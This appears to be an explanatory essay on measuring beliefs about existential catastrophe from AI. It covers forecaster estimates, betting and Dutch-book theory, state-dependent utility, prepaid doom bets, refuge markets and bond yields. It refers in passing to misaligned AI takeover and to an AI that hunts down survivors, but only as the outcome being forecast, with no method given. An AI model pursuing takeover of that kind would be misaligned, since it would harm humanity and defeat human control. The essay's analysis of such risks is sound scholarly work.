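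Skeptical samples, like the one that gave 0.12% in 2023, deserve the same suspicion. Estimates vary widely among forecasters with good records. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, one such group, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A reader of the tournament results noticed that Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done very well in a 2023 contest and both gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny and that anyone already worried about AI would be quick to notice this pattern.

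### Judging individuals by their records

Members of the same group differ so much that group labels are a crude guide, which is a reason to look at individuals. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people who defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk should first consider his mixed record of dramatic predictions about technology, including early, confident ones about nanotechnology and the arrival of advanced AI. Critics replied that Garfinkel had picked out the failures, that Yudkowsky was very young when he made some of the predictions and had since disowned them, and that readers would do better to judge Yudkowsky's arguments.

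The complaint about selection is serious because a list of someone's worst forecasts can make anybody look unreliable. A fair test would compare every forecast the person made on a topic, with its probability, to what others were saying at the time. Few public figures have left a record like that. An old mistake should count for less if the person was young or later retracted it, but it shouldn't be ignored, particularly if their current argument has the same structure. Telling people to judge the arguments doesn't help those who wanted someone to defer to because they couldn't judge the arguments themselves.

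Even a complete forecasting record would help answer only part of the question. If someone foresaw the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s, their estimate of how soon dangerous systems could exist deserves attention, but that is only one row of a table like Carlsmith's. Another row is whether people could regain control of such systems after they had done serious damage. No record yet covers that question, and the most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about it as much as everyone else did.

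## Why a person's price for a bet can differ from the person's belief

A forecaster with no track record can show that she takes her estimate seriously by betting on it, since people are likely to think harder before betting on a number than before stating it. But the price she would pay depends on what the money would be worth to her as well as on what she believes. Even if she thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, she would pay almost nothing for a contract that pays $100 afterward, because the money would be worth little to her then. Someone who sees only her price can't work out her belief from it.

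### Fair prices and Dutch books

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of measuring belief by betting in the 1920s and 1930s. In de Finetti's version, a person names a price for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and must be willing to either buy or sell at that price. If she names 20 cents, her degree of belief is 20%. Baccelli (2015) explains the appeal of this method in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. A bettor is trying only to profit from how she thinks the world will turn out, not to change it, so her bets should show the beliefs she is ready to act on.

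The Dutch book argument is meant to show that a person's prices for bets should obey the axioms of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who will pay 51 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays out $1, so she loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true.

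A forecaster can be exploited in the same way if she gives 12% to extinction, 8% to a permanent collapse short of extinction, and 25% to existential catastrophe, which means either of the two. A bookmaker can sell her a $100 contract on existential catastrophe for $25, and buy $100 contracts on extinction and on collapse from her for $12 and $8. She loses $5 whether or not a disaster happens, because the contract payouts cancel out if one does.

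Vineberg (2016) notes in an encyclopedia entry that Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book only in passing, and that philosophers still argue about what he meant it to show. Even if the argument works, it concerns only whether a person's prices are consistent with one another. Someone who prices a bet on a catastrophe at 90 cents and a bet against it at 10 cents is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone with those prices reversed.

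### A contract that pays on the buyer's death

A reply to *When people ask for your P(doom)* describes a person who sees a 20% chance of dying in a car accident and doesn't care what happens to their money afterwards. Someone offers them a contract that costs $10 and pays $100 if they die that way. It would pay $20 on average, twice its cost, but they should refuse because it pays only when the money is useless to them. Since they would pay nothing for the contract, anyone who inferred their belief from that price would conclude that they thought a fatal accident was impossible.

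The same person should be willing to pay nearly $100 for the opposite contract, which pays $100 if they don't die in an accident, although they think it has only an 80% chance of paying. If they die, the seller keeps the money, but they would have had no use for it.

The size of the distortion depends on how much less the money is worth. Let p be a forecaster's probability of catastrophe, m₁ the worth to her of an extra dollar if the catastrophe happens, and m₂ its worth if it doesn't. She pays q for a contract that pays $1 after a catastrophe, and the bet is too small to change m₁ or m₂. If the catastrophe happens she gains 1 − q dollars, and otherwise she loses q dollars. She breaks even when

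p(1 − q)m₁ = (1 − p)q·m₂

Solving for q gives her price:

q = p·m₁/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂)

In terms of odds, her price is her belief multiplied by m₁/m₂. A tournament score that may not count after a catastrophe distorts a forecast in the same way. For a forecaster who believes 20%, the formula gives these prices:

| Worth of a dollar after the catastrophe, compared with its worth otherwise | Price of a contract that pays $1 |
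|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 71 cents |
| The same | 20 cents |
| Half as much | 11 cents |
| A tenth as much | 2.4 cents |
| Nothing | 0 |

The top row explains why people buy insurance. Homeowners may pay more for fire insurance than it returns on average, even if they agree with the insurer on the chance of a fire, because a dollar is worth more to someone whose house has burned down. A collapse might have the same effect if it left survivors who still used money.

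An existential catastrophe can include very different outcomes, so m₁ is an average over them. Suppose the forecaster's 20% is split evenly between extinction, after which money is worthless, and a permanent dictatorship, in which a dollar is worth a fifth of what it would otherwise be. A dollar is then worth a tenth as much on average, and she would pay 2.4 cents for the bet. Nearly all of that price comes from the value she expects money to have under the dictatorship.

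Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary finance. The same LessWrong reply describes someone who buys mostly in euros and is willing to pay 30 cents on the dollar for a contract that pays if the dollar loses half its value. The payout would then buy only half as much. By the formula, a price of 30% means this person puts the chance of the fall at about 46%.

The Dutch book argument can't be used to detect this gap between price and belief. A forecaster who would pay 2.4 cents for the contract on catastrophe would pay 97.6 cents for the contract on its absence. The two prices add up to $1, so they obey the axioms of probability even though they differ from the probabilities she believes.

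### Why more bets don't help

Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that a prize's value depends on which state of the world the winner is in. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, raised the problem with Savage, a statistician whose theory derives both a person's probabilities and the values they place on outcomes from their choices alone.

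Baccelli develops Aumann's example. Mrs. Smith is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband, a surgeon who knows the procedure, puts her chance of survival at 50%, and she may rely on his opinion in deciding whether to go ahead. If she died, he would enjoy everything half as much. He would therefore pay 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if she dies and 67 cents for one that pays $1 if she lives. A decision theorist who took these prices for beliefs would tell Mrs. Smith that her husband gave her a two in three chance of survival. If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, the decision theorist would report that he was certain she would live.

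Offering Mr. Smith more bets won't correct the mistake. The value he puts on a dollar in each outcome is the probability of that outcome multiplied by what the dollar is worth to him there. That is 0.5 × 1 if his wife lives and 0.5 × 0.5 if she dies, a ratio of two to one. Another man who gives her a two in three chance of living, and to whom money is worth the same either way, has the same ratio, so the two would make identical choices in every bet anyone could offer them. Savage's method yields the second man's probabilities for both because it rests on the assumption that money is worth the same in every state. According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion is that someone who cares which prize they would get if an event happened must think the event is possible.

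An observer can sometimes tell that a person's bets aren't a simple guide to his beliefs by varying the prize. Suppose that Mr. Smith would become more cautious if he were widowed, so that x dollars would be worth x to him if his wife lived and √x if she died. He gives her death a 50% chance and some particular kind of recovery a 10% chance. With a $100 prize he would rather bet on the recovery, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3. His preference flips even though his beliefs stay the same. When money is worth half as much at every prize, as in the earlier case, varying the prize doesn't help the observer because the preference never flips.

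Savage replied to Aumann that such cases are badly described. Mr. Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and my wife has died", rather than between sums of money, and each of those outcomes can have a fixed value. Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires preferences among impossible bets, including one that delivers "$50 and my wife has lived" if she dies. Applying the method to extinction would mean asking what a forecaster would pay for a bet that delivers $50 and a thriving civilization if civilization has ended.

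### Assumptions that separate belief from value

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, recover a person's probabilities by adding the requirement that her actual preferences be consistent with those she would have if the states of the world had stated, hypothetical probabilities.

In a simple version of the idea, the forecaster would pay 9.1 cents for the $1 contract if she knew that the chance of catastrophe was 50%. That price implies odds of 1 to 10, while a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, so a dollar must be worth a tenth as much to her after a catastrophe. Her actual price is 2.4 cents, or odds of 1 to 40. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 1 to 4, so she believes the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

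The hypothetical question is the method's weak point. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability and doesn't guarantee a single answer. If the forecaster were asked instead about a 10% chance, and her answer implied that money would be worth a fifth as much, her price of 2.4 cents would translate into a belief of 11%.

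A later system by Karni and Schmeidler does produce a single answer, by asking people to compare prospects that carry different probabilities of the event. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) requires that people's preferences among these prospects and their preferences among ordinary bets both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that the two agree within each state. Baccelli thinks this is the most promising approach but points out that it requires comparing impossible options. Mr. Smith would have to say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed". He could never face that choice, because his wife would have to be certain to live under one option and certain to die under the other. The method therefore relies partly on what people say about imaginary situations, which betting was supposed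 to avoid. Baccelli argues that any full solution has to do this when the bettor can't influence the event.

Even this method can't recover a probability when money would be worth nothing. The devastated Mr. Smith would pay nothing for a contract on his wife's death at any hypothetical probability. His answers show that he doesn't care about the money, so we can't conclude from his price that he thinks her death is impossible, but we still don't know what he believes. The same problem arises with extinction for anyone who wants money only to spend it. Hypothetical questions are more useful for a collapse that leaves people alive to spend their winnings.

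### Risk aversion

De Finetti's method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor no matter how much money she already has. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) call this reasonable for small stakes, but the error grows quickly with the size of the bet. For example, a woman might have $10,000, value wealth logarithmically (so that each doubling is worth the same to her), and give some ordinary event a 20% chance. She would pay up to $19.92 for a contract that pays $100 if the event happens, close to the fair price of $20. For a contract that pays $10,000, she would pay only about $1,430, which would suggest a belief of 14% if read as her fair price.

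She can detect this effect by also asking herself for a selling price. She would want about $3,250 to sell the $10,000 contract, so her buying and selling prices are 14% and 32%, and her belief lies between them. State-dependent utility leaves no such gap. If money is worth a tenth as much after a catastrophe, a forecaster who believes 20% will both buy and sell small contracts at 2.4 cents. De Finetti's test of whether a person would take either side of a bet therefore detects risk aversion but not state-dependent utility, which is the larger problem.

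The chapter *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), which Joseph Kadane first wrote with Robert Winkler, shows when three methods recover an expert's true probability. The methods are comparing the event with a lottery, scoring the expert's forecasts, and having the expert price promissory notes. All three work if every dollar is worth the same to the expert. If not, the lottery still works if the expert has nothing else at stake in the event, while scores and notes work only if the payments are also very small. All three can fail if the expert is risk averse and also has an outside stake in the event, as everyone does in human extinction.

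Kadane and colleagues found especially extreme distortions in a market that has reached equilibrium. For example, a trader who thinks a contract is too cheap keeps buying until one more isn't worth the risk. If asked at that point what she would pay for another, she would give the market price of 10%, even if she believes the probability is 20%. Her belief affects only how many contracts she already holds.

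Experimenters can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying forecasters in lottery tickets, so that a better forecast gives a greater chance of winning one fixed prize. Because forecasters either win the prize or don't, how much they value each extra dollar no longer matters. This method doesn't solve the problem of betting on extinction, since a winning ticket would be as worthless as cash if humanity died out.

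### What an offer to bet reveals

A person may also turn down a bet that looks good because of who is offering it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and an employee of an AI company offers to sell her a contract for $8 that pays $100 if it does. At 10%, the contract is worth $10, but the employee may have inside information. If such an employee is twice as likely to make the offer when the sign won't appear as when it will, the forecaster's odds should fall from 1:9 to 1:18. That is a probability of about 5.3%, which makes the contract worth about $5.30. She should refuse it, even if 10% was her honest estimate before the offer.

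An offer to bet gives a forecaster new information about what someone else believes, which can affect her price. She can keep that information out of her price by imagining that she names a price first and a coin toss then decides whether she buys or sells, since the toss carries no information about the event. She also has a reason not to name a price that is too high or too low, because she could end up on either side of the bet.

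Offers to bet on extinction reveal much less about a person's beliefs than offers to bet on most other events. Someone who sells a $100 contract on extinction for $1 keeps the dollar if humanity survives and never has to pay if it doesn't. A seller who is 90% confident of extinction would make that offer as readily as one who thinks extinction is absurdly unlikely, so the offer gives a forecaster little reason to change her mind. Bettors can avoid this problem by paying the worried side in advance, with repayment due if humanity survives, but such a loan raises other problems.

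### Finding one's own betting odds

A forecaster can still have an all-things-considered probability despite these problems, but they affect how she should look for it. The simplest fix is to imagine that the winnings would be equally valuable in every outcome, which sets m₁ equal to m₂ in the formula and makes her price equal to her belief. This can be hard to imagine, because someone who tries to picture spending $100 after human extinction may keep noticing that she would be dead. It may be easier to picture two observers on a distant planet who are betting on what happens to the Earth, know everything she knows, and will be equally well off either way. She can then ask what price would be fair between them.

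Another common test compares the event with a draw from an urn of 100 balls. The forecaster chooses between $100 if the catastrophe happens and $100 if someone draws a red ball, and changes the number of red balls until she has no preference. Since the prize is the same, risk aversion mostly drops out. But the test fails if the prize for a catastrophe is money paid after it. The bet on catastrophe is worth p·m₁ per dollar to her. If a share r of the balls are red, the bet on the urn is worth r(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂), because it can pay in either kind of world. Setting the two equal gives

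r = p·m₁/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂)

which is the formula for her price again. If money would be worth a tenth as much after the catastrophe, she will settle on two or three red balls instead of 20. The remedy is to leave out the prize and ask only which is more likely, the catastrophe or a red ball. The urn is still useful without any money, because it is easier to compare a risk with 20 balls in 100 than to judge whether "20%" feels right.

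Betting on early warning signs avoids the main problem, because people can settle such bets while money still has its normal value, but it tests only part of the forecast. The forecaster who gives a sign a 10% chance, and whose estimate would become 56% if it appeared and 16% if it didn't, has an overall estimate of 20%. If she learned from losing bets that such signs are twice as common as she had thought, she would give the sign a 20% chance, and her overall estimate would rise only to 24%. If the 16% should have been 5%, her overall estimate would fall to about 10%, but she couldn't learn this by betting on the sign.

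People who bet on warning signs can also cheat by influencing the result. Baccelli mentions an archer who can collect $100 if he misses a target. He may miss on purpose, so the bets he accepts are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. Few people could cause an existential catastrophe to win a bet, and nobody would profit much from it, but an employee of an AI company might well be able to influence whether its next model passes a test. Bets on warning signs are most informative when the bettors have no control over the result.

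The remaining option is to ask people directly what they believe. Economists tend to distrust this, because people risk nothing by answering and may not act on what they say. The LessWrong respondent who often gives a "signaling answer" shows that the worry is reasonable in conversation. A forecaster asking herself in private has less reason to pretend. For extinction, the alternatives are also worse, because any method that pays money after the event will produce a price of zero from someone who would have no use for the money by then. Someone who reports her betting odds is stating a belief, so she can say 20% and still turn down the $10 contract without contradicting herself.

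## Bets and market prices on the end of the world

People who disagree about whether the world will end can bet on it if the optimist pays first. The pessimist gets the money now, can spend it right away, and repays it with a premium only if the world still exists on an agreed date. But prepayment turns the bet into a loan, so whether she should accept depends on interest rates as well as her beliefs.

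### The break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives X now and must pay Y after T years if the world survives, both adjusted for inflation. Let p be her probability that the world ends first. Let r be the highest real interest rate (the rate above inflation) that she would pay on an ordinary loan if she were sure the world would survive. A dollar due in T years then weighs on her like 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today, and there is a 1 − p chance that she will have to pay it. She breaks even when

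X = (1 − p)Y/(1 + r)^T

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T/Y

She should accept if her own probability is higher than this.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values has ended the world by January 1, 2030. The probability of catastrophe at which the bet broke even was 50% at a real interest rate of zero, 35% at 2% and 6% at 5%. At about 5.5%, $100 grows to $200 in 13 years and the break-even probability falls to zero, so someone willing to pay that rate could take the money without expecting any catastrophe. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

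The bet also covers a narrower event than existential catastrophe. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win after a collapse that left a few thousand survivors, or under a permanent dictatorship run by AI. He would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

### Sumner's objection

Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked under Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to pay back his mortgage either if the world ended. He then suggested that the difference was the public debate, because two prominent intellectuals were going on record with predictions in a way that people would notice. Without that debate, he thought, the bet was just a loan.

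Sumner was right about the money, but the public record is useful only if it reflects what the parties believe, and Yudkowsky said that his side might not. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol at Go and the other against Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky proposed this bet to use Caplan's winning streak for the world's benefit, and stressed that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". People who cite it as evidence that Yudkowsky gave doom by 2030 a 50% chance ignore both this disclaimer and 13 years of interest.

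The same discussion mentions an older bet with a different structure. A reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, he should accept if he thinks the chance of both happening is less than 1%. He could think this because he is nearly certain that such an AI would kill everyone, or because he doubts that anyone will ever build one.

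### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has twice bet on the pessimist's side, on much shorter terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first bet. Colbourn had said human-level AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

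The second bet has the same terms as Yudkowsky's. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. The table gives the lowest probability of doom at which the pessimist should have accepted each bet.

| Real interest rate | Caplan–Yudkowsky (13 years) | Grilo–Colbourn (3.7 years) | Caplan–Colbourn (about 4 years) |
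|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | Any | 29% | 27% |
| Rate at which the bet is only a loan | 5.5% | 21% | 19% |

Colbourn's bets look more informative than Yudkowsky's, because few people would pay 19 or 21% above inflation for an ordinary loan. But he had other reasons to accept. He thought money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. He also hoped his investments would more than double if the world survived, in which case taking Grilo's money instead of selling them would be profitable even with no chance of doom. Above all, he wanted publicity, to "put my money where my mouth is". He had offered to bet as much as $250,000, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the risk altogether.

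One critic told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed €10,000 from a bank, given it to PauseAI, and owed about €15,000 four years later. Neither a bank nor Grilo could collect after extinction, so the cheaper loan was better than the bet however likely the borrower thought extinction was. Grilo answered that a pessimist should use up the cheaper loans and then take the bet too. Colbourn had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, and feared that the rate might pass 15%, though even that would have cost less than Grilo's terms.

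Another reader thought it slightly harmful to present such a bet as a statement of belief while expecting to lose money and make up for it in publicity. Colbourn disputed the premise, since he saw about a 50% chance that doom would cancel the debt. By his own figures, the bet was reasonable compared with having no money for PauseAI, but a poor deal compared with the crypto loan. Publicity is the most likely explanation for the difference.

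A prepaid bet therefore reveals at most a lower bound on the pessimist's probability. To calculate it, an observer must know what interest she would otherwise pay, and must assume that she accepted for the money and had no cheaper way to borrow. The bound on the optimist's side is equally loose. Grilo expected stocks to return 5% a year, so he needed a 60% chance of full repayment. By accepting, he showed that he put the combined chance of doom and default below 40%, a bound far higher than one in ten million.

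### Default and collateral

Default was probably the larger risk for Grilo, who expected to realize only about 90% of the bet's potential benefit. Even someone who bet in good faith might default. One reader pointed out that a person who still believed in January 2028 that the world was almost certainly about to end would have a reason to spend the €20,000 on preventing that instead of repaying. Grilo expected that by then the world would look much as it did in 2024 and Colbourn would be no more worried than before. Colbourn said he valued his reputation more than the sums involved.

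Strangers want better security than that, but providing it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If the pessimist has to lock up $20,000 in cash to receive $10,000, she has less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. A house would be better collateral because she could keep living in it, but Colbourn had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Automated contracts in cryptocurrency require collateral worth more than the debt, in case prices crash.

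Caplan also says he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their own view seriously. This argument has some force against extreme views. Someone who is 90% sure of doom within four years, and who would otherwise pay at most 2% a year on a loan, should be willing to pay about 81%. If she thought the chance of doom was 20%, she should pay only up to about 8%. Many personal loans cost more than that, so her failure to borrow would not be evidence that she doesn't believe her estimate.

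### Contracts that pay on extinction

On a public exchange, where traders don't prepay one another, a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct should trade near zero whatever the traders believe, because no buyer could ever collect. A price above zero wouldn't show that traders fear extinction either. Suppose the exchange makes sellers deposit the full dollar until the contract expires and pays them no interest. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, it wouldn't be worth selling a ten-year contract for less than 32 cents, so a few people buying as a joke or to make a point could hold the price anywhere below that.

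The opposite contract pays $1 if humanity survives to a certain date. Comparing its price with that of another asset doesn't reveal the chance of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that the ratio between the prices of two payments due on the same date doesn't depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then. A survival contract and a safe government bond that mature on the same day both pay $1 if humanity survives, so they should cost the same whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 60%.

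The price of either one in today's money is informative, because the buyer could have spent that money before the end. Anyone who buys a 30-year bond is in the optimist's position in a prepaid bet. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, likewise observed that lending money privately until after a supposed doomsday is equivalent to betting that the world will not end.

Pessimists can also try to profit before the catastrophe. Strange Loop Canon, a blog, considers options that pay if stock prices crash, bets on market volatility, and a custom "AI Collapse Linked Note" from a bank. These pay off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. The blogger first suspected that pessimists were making excuses, but came to agree with them that there is nothing to trade on if doom is sudden and the day before it looks like any other.

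### Refuge tickets

Hanson wanted an asset that people could trade now and that would keep its value until as close to the end of the world as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposed selling tickets to a refuge, perhaps in a mine, stocked with years of food and home to several dozen people trained to survive afterward. Each ticket would reserve a place for an amateur during a particular period. People should pay more for a ticket if a disaster is more likely in that period.

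Refuge ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* corrects for this by pairing each refuge with a resort that is about as comfortable but offers little protection, such as a cheap airport hotel with the refuge dug underneath. Hanson measures danger by how many resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket. He estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

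A simplified version of the pricing shows what the measure can detect. Let R be the price of a resort ticket, d the chance of a disaster during the stay, s how much the refuge improves a person's chance of surviving one, and V the money value she puts on surviving. The refuge ticket is worth

R + d·s·V

If R is $50, d is one in 50,000, s is one half and V is $5 million, a refuge ticket costs $100, or as much as two resort tickets. Nobody knows s or V well enough to calculate d from the price. But Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy, such as a geoengineering program. If a refuge ticket costs as much as three resort tickets with the program and two without it, the program doubles the premium for safety from one resort ticket to two. If the program doesn't affect s or V, traders must think it doubles the risk.

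Readers objected that the people in power would seize the refuges in a crisis, and that a ticket holder would probably not get there in time. Hanson's scheme can tolerate much of this because it needs only a substantial chance that the tickets will be honored. Comparisons between policies are distorted only if the policy itself changes that chance. Disasters that also kill everyone in the refuge are a harder problem, because s is zero for them and they add nothing to the price however likely they are. Refuge tickets could therefore be informative about pandemics or nuclear war, but nearly useless about an AI that hunts down survivors.

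Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that competition does little to weed out traders who underestimate existential risk. Traders who overestimate a risk lose a little money all the time and eventually run out, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and even then only if people honor the bets. If the true risk were 1% a year, a trader who treated it as zero would have a 37% chance of going a century without losing money on it.

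Armstrong prefers markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident at a biotechnology lab. These happen often enough that bettors would lose bets by making either kind of error. Forecasters would still need a model to infer the chance of extinction from near misses, and some routes to an AI takeover may not produce any. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. As with self-resolving markets, the later bettors may all make the same mistake.

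### Betting on protective policies

A pessimist could also bet that governments will act to prevent the catastrophe, such as by halting the construction of AI data centers or signing a treaty. She wins if the policy passes, which makes her more likely to live to enjoy the money, and loses if it fails, when she is less likely to need it.

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* argues that bettors will pay more than their own probabilities imply for a contract on any event that makes extinction less likely, because they can spend their winnings only if they survive. Suppose a forecaster gives a moratorium a 30% chance of passing. She thinks the chance of extinction before she could spend her winnings is 10% if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. She then has a 27% chance of seeing the moratorium pass and surviving, and a 35% chance of seeing it fail and surviving. The most she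 will pay for a contract worth $1 if the moratorium passes is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35), or 44 cents, rather than 30 cents.

An observer who read the 44-cent price as her probability of a moratorium would overestimate that probability. If the observer knew that she actually believed 30%, dividing the odds implied by the price by the odds implied by her belief would give 1.8, which is how many times likelier she thinks survival is with the moratorium than without it. This would still not reveal her estimate of the overall risk. Survival chances of 90% with the moratorium and 50% without it give a factor of 1.8 and a total risk of 38%, while chances of 18% and 10% give the same factor but a total risk of 88%.

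The direction of the distortion is also uncertain if she wants the money to reduce the risk. She may value it most when a policy has only just passed or failed, and much less when the world is already safe or beyond help. Her bet also offers a small reward to anyone who helps block the policy, and ties up money she could have spent supporting it.

### Expected doom and interest rates

The largest market that might contain a forecast of doom is the one for government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), long-term real interest rates would be high. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be fabulously rich have little. With fewer savers, borrowers must pay more. A standard formula called the Ramsey rule expresses this as

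r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. The term ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and g at 2% a year, r is 3%. If g were 30% a year, r would be 31%.

A constant yearly risk of extinction adds roughly its own size to ρ. Spreading various totals evenly over time gives these additions to the real interest rate:

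| Chance of extinction | Period | Added to the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 30 years | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 30 years | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 10 years | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 10 years | 23 points |

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero earlier that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

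For extinction, the table supports only part of that conclusion. Rates that low are hard to reconcile with investors expecting a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. But a 20% chance over 30 years would add less than a percentage point, an effect that other influences on interest rates could easily obscure. Estimating the probability from a rate also requires guessing what the rate would have been without the risk. If investors would otherwise have accepted 1%, a rate of 1.6% implies a 16% chance of extinction in 30 years. The implied chance is 38% if they would have accepted 0%, and 0% if they would have wanted 1.6% anyway.

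In theory, extinction risk is more reliably linked to interest rates than growth is. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same economists' academic version, finds that a higher risk of death raises real rates in every standard family of models. Growth may not raise them in every case. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing, and the academic version itself allows that people could keep saving, however rich they became, if new products worth buying kept appearing.

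Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how existential risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Disasters that people expect to survive can have the opposite effect, because people save to prepare for them. Existential catastrophes include collapses with survivors, so fear of one could put both upward and downward pressure on interest rates.

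A more basic objection is that an investor who foresees extinction can't reliably profit from it. She can bet that interest rates will rise, but she wins only if other people come to agree with her early enough for her to spend the money. She also can't move rates by saving less, because one person's spending is tiny next to the world's savings. Tens of millions of people would have to change their habits. On this view, interest rates reflect the opinions of well-off savers more than the judgment of the best-informed traders.

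In the academic version, Chow and colleagues reply that markets could price in a catastrophe even if consumers ignored it, as long as financial traders saw it coming. The objection seems stronger for a sudden extinction, because a winning position is worth nothing to its holder on the last day, so nobody should pay for it the day before. If the public is likely to become afraid years ahead, traders can anticipate that fear, and the argument becomes somewhat stronger again.

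### Bond yields around AI releases

More recent research looks at changes in rates instead of their level. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If each release brought transformative AI closer, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

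The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The statistical evidence is suggestive. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of so large a change by chance was about 4% or 8%, depending on the test, after correction for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the effect was not significant on either test.

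In the simplest model, the average release corresponds either to slower expected growth or to a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and abundance so great that money no longer matters. This is not good evidence that new models reassured investors about extinction. Thirty such falls, if they lasted, would add up to nearly three percentage points a year, so investors would have needed to put the yearly risk in 2022 above the entire 30-year real interest rate.

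Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for falling yields that don't involve doom. AI may enrich people who already save a large share of their income, which would push yields down. It may also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes a related argument that falling yields needn't mean pessimism about growth. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between the explanations using their data. Björkegren, however, found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download and fell around the release of others.

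Whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates depends on the model an economist chooses. Maresca (2025) found that a race to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives could push rates up well in advance. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Neither result concerns extinction, but both weaken the inference that low rates mean investors expect nothing unusual. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% over the next few decades therefore has little reason to change her estimate just because bond yields are low.

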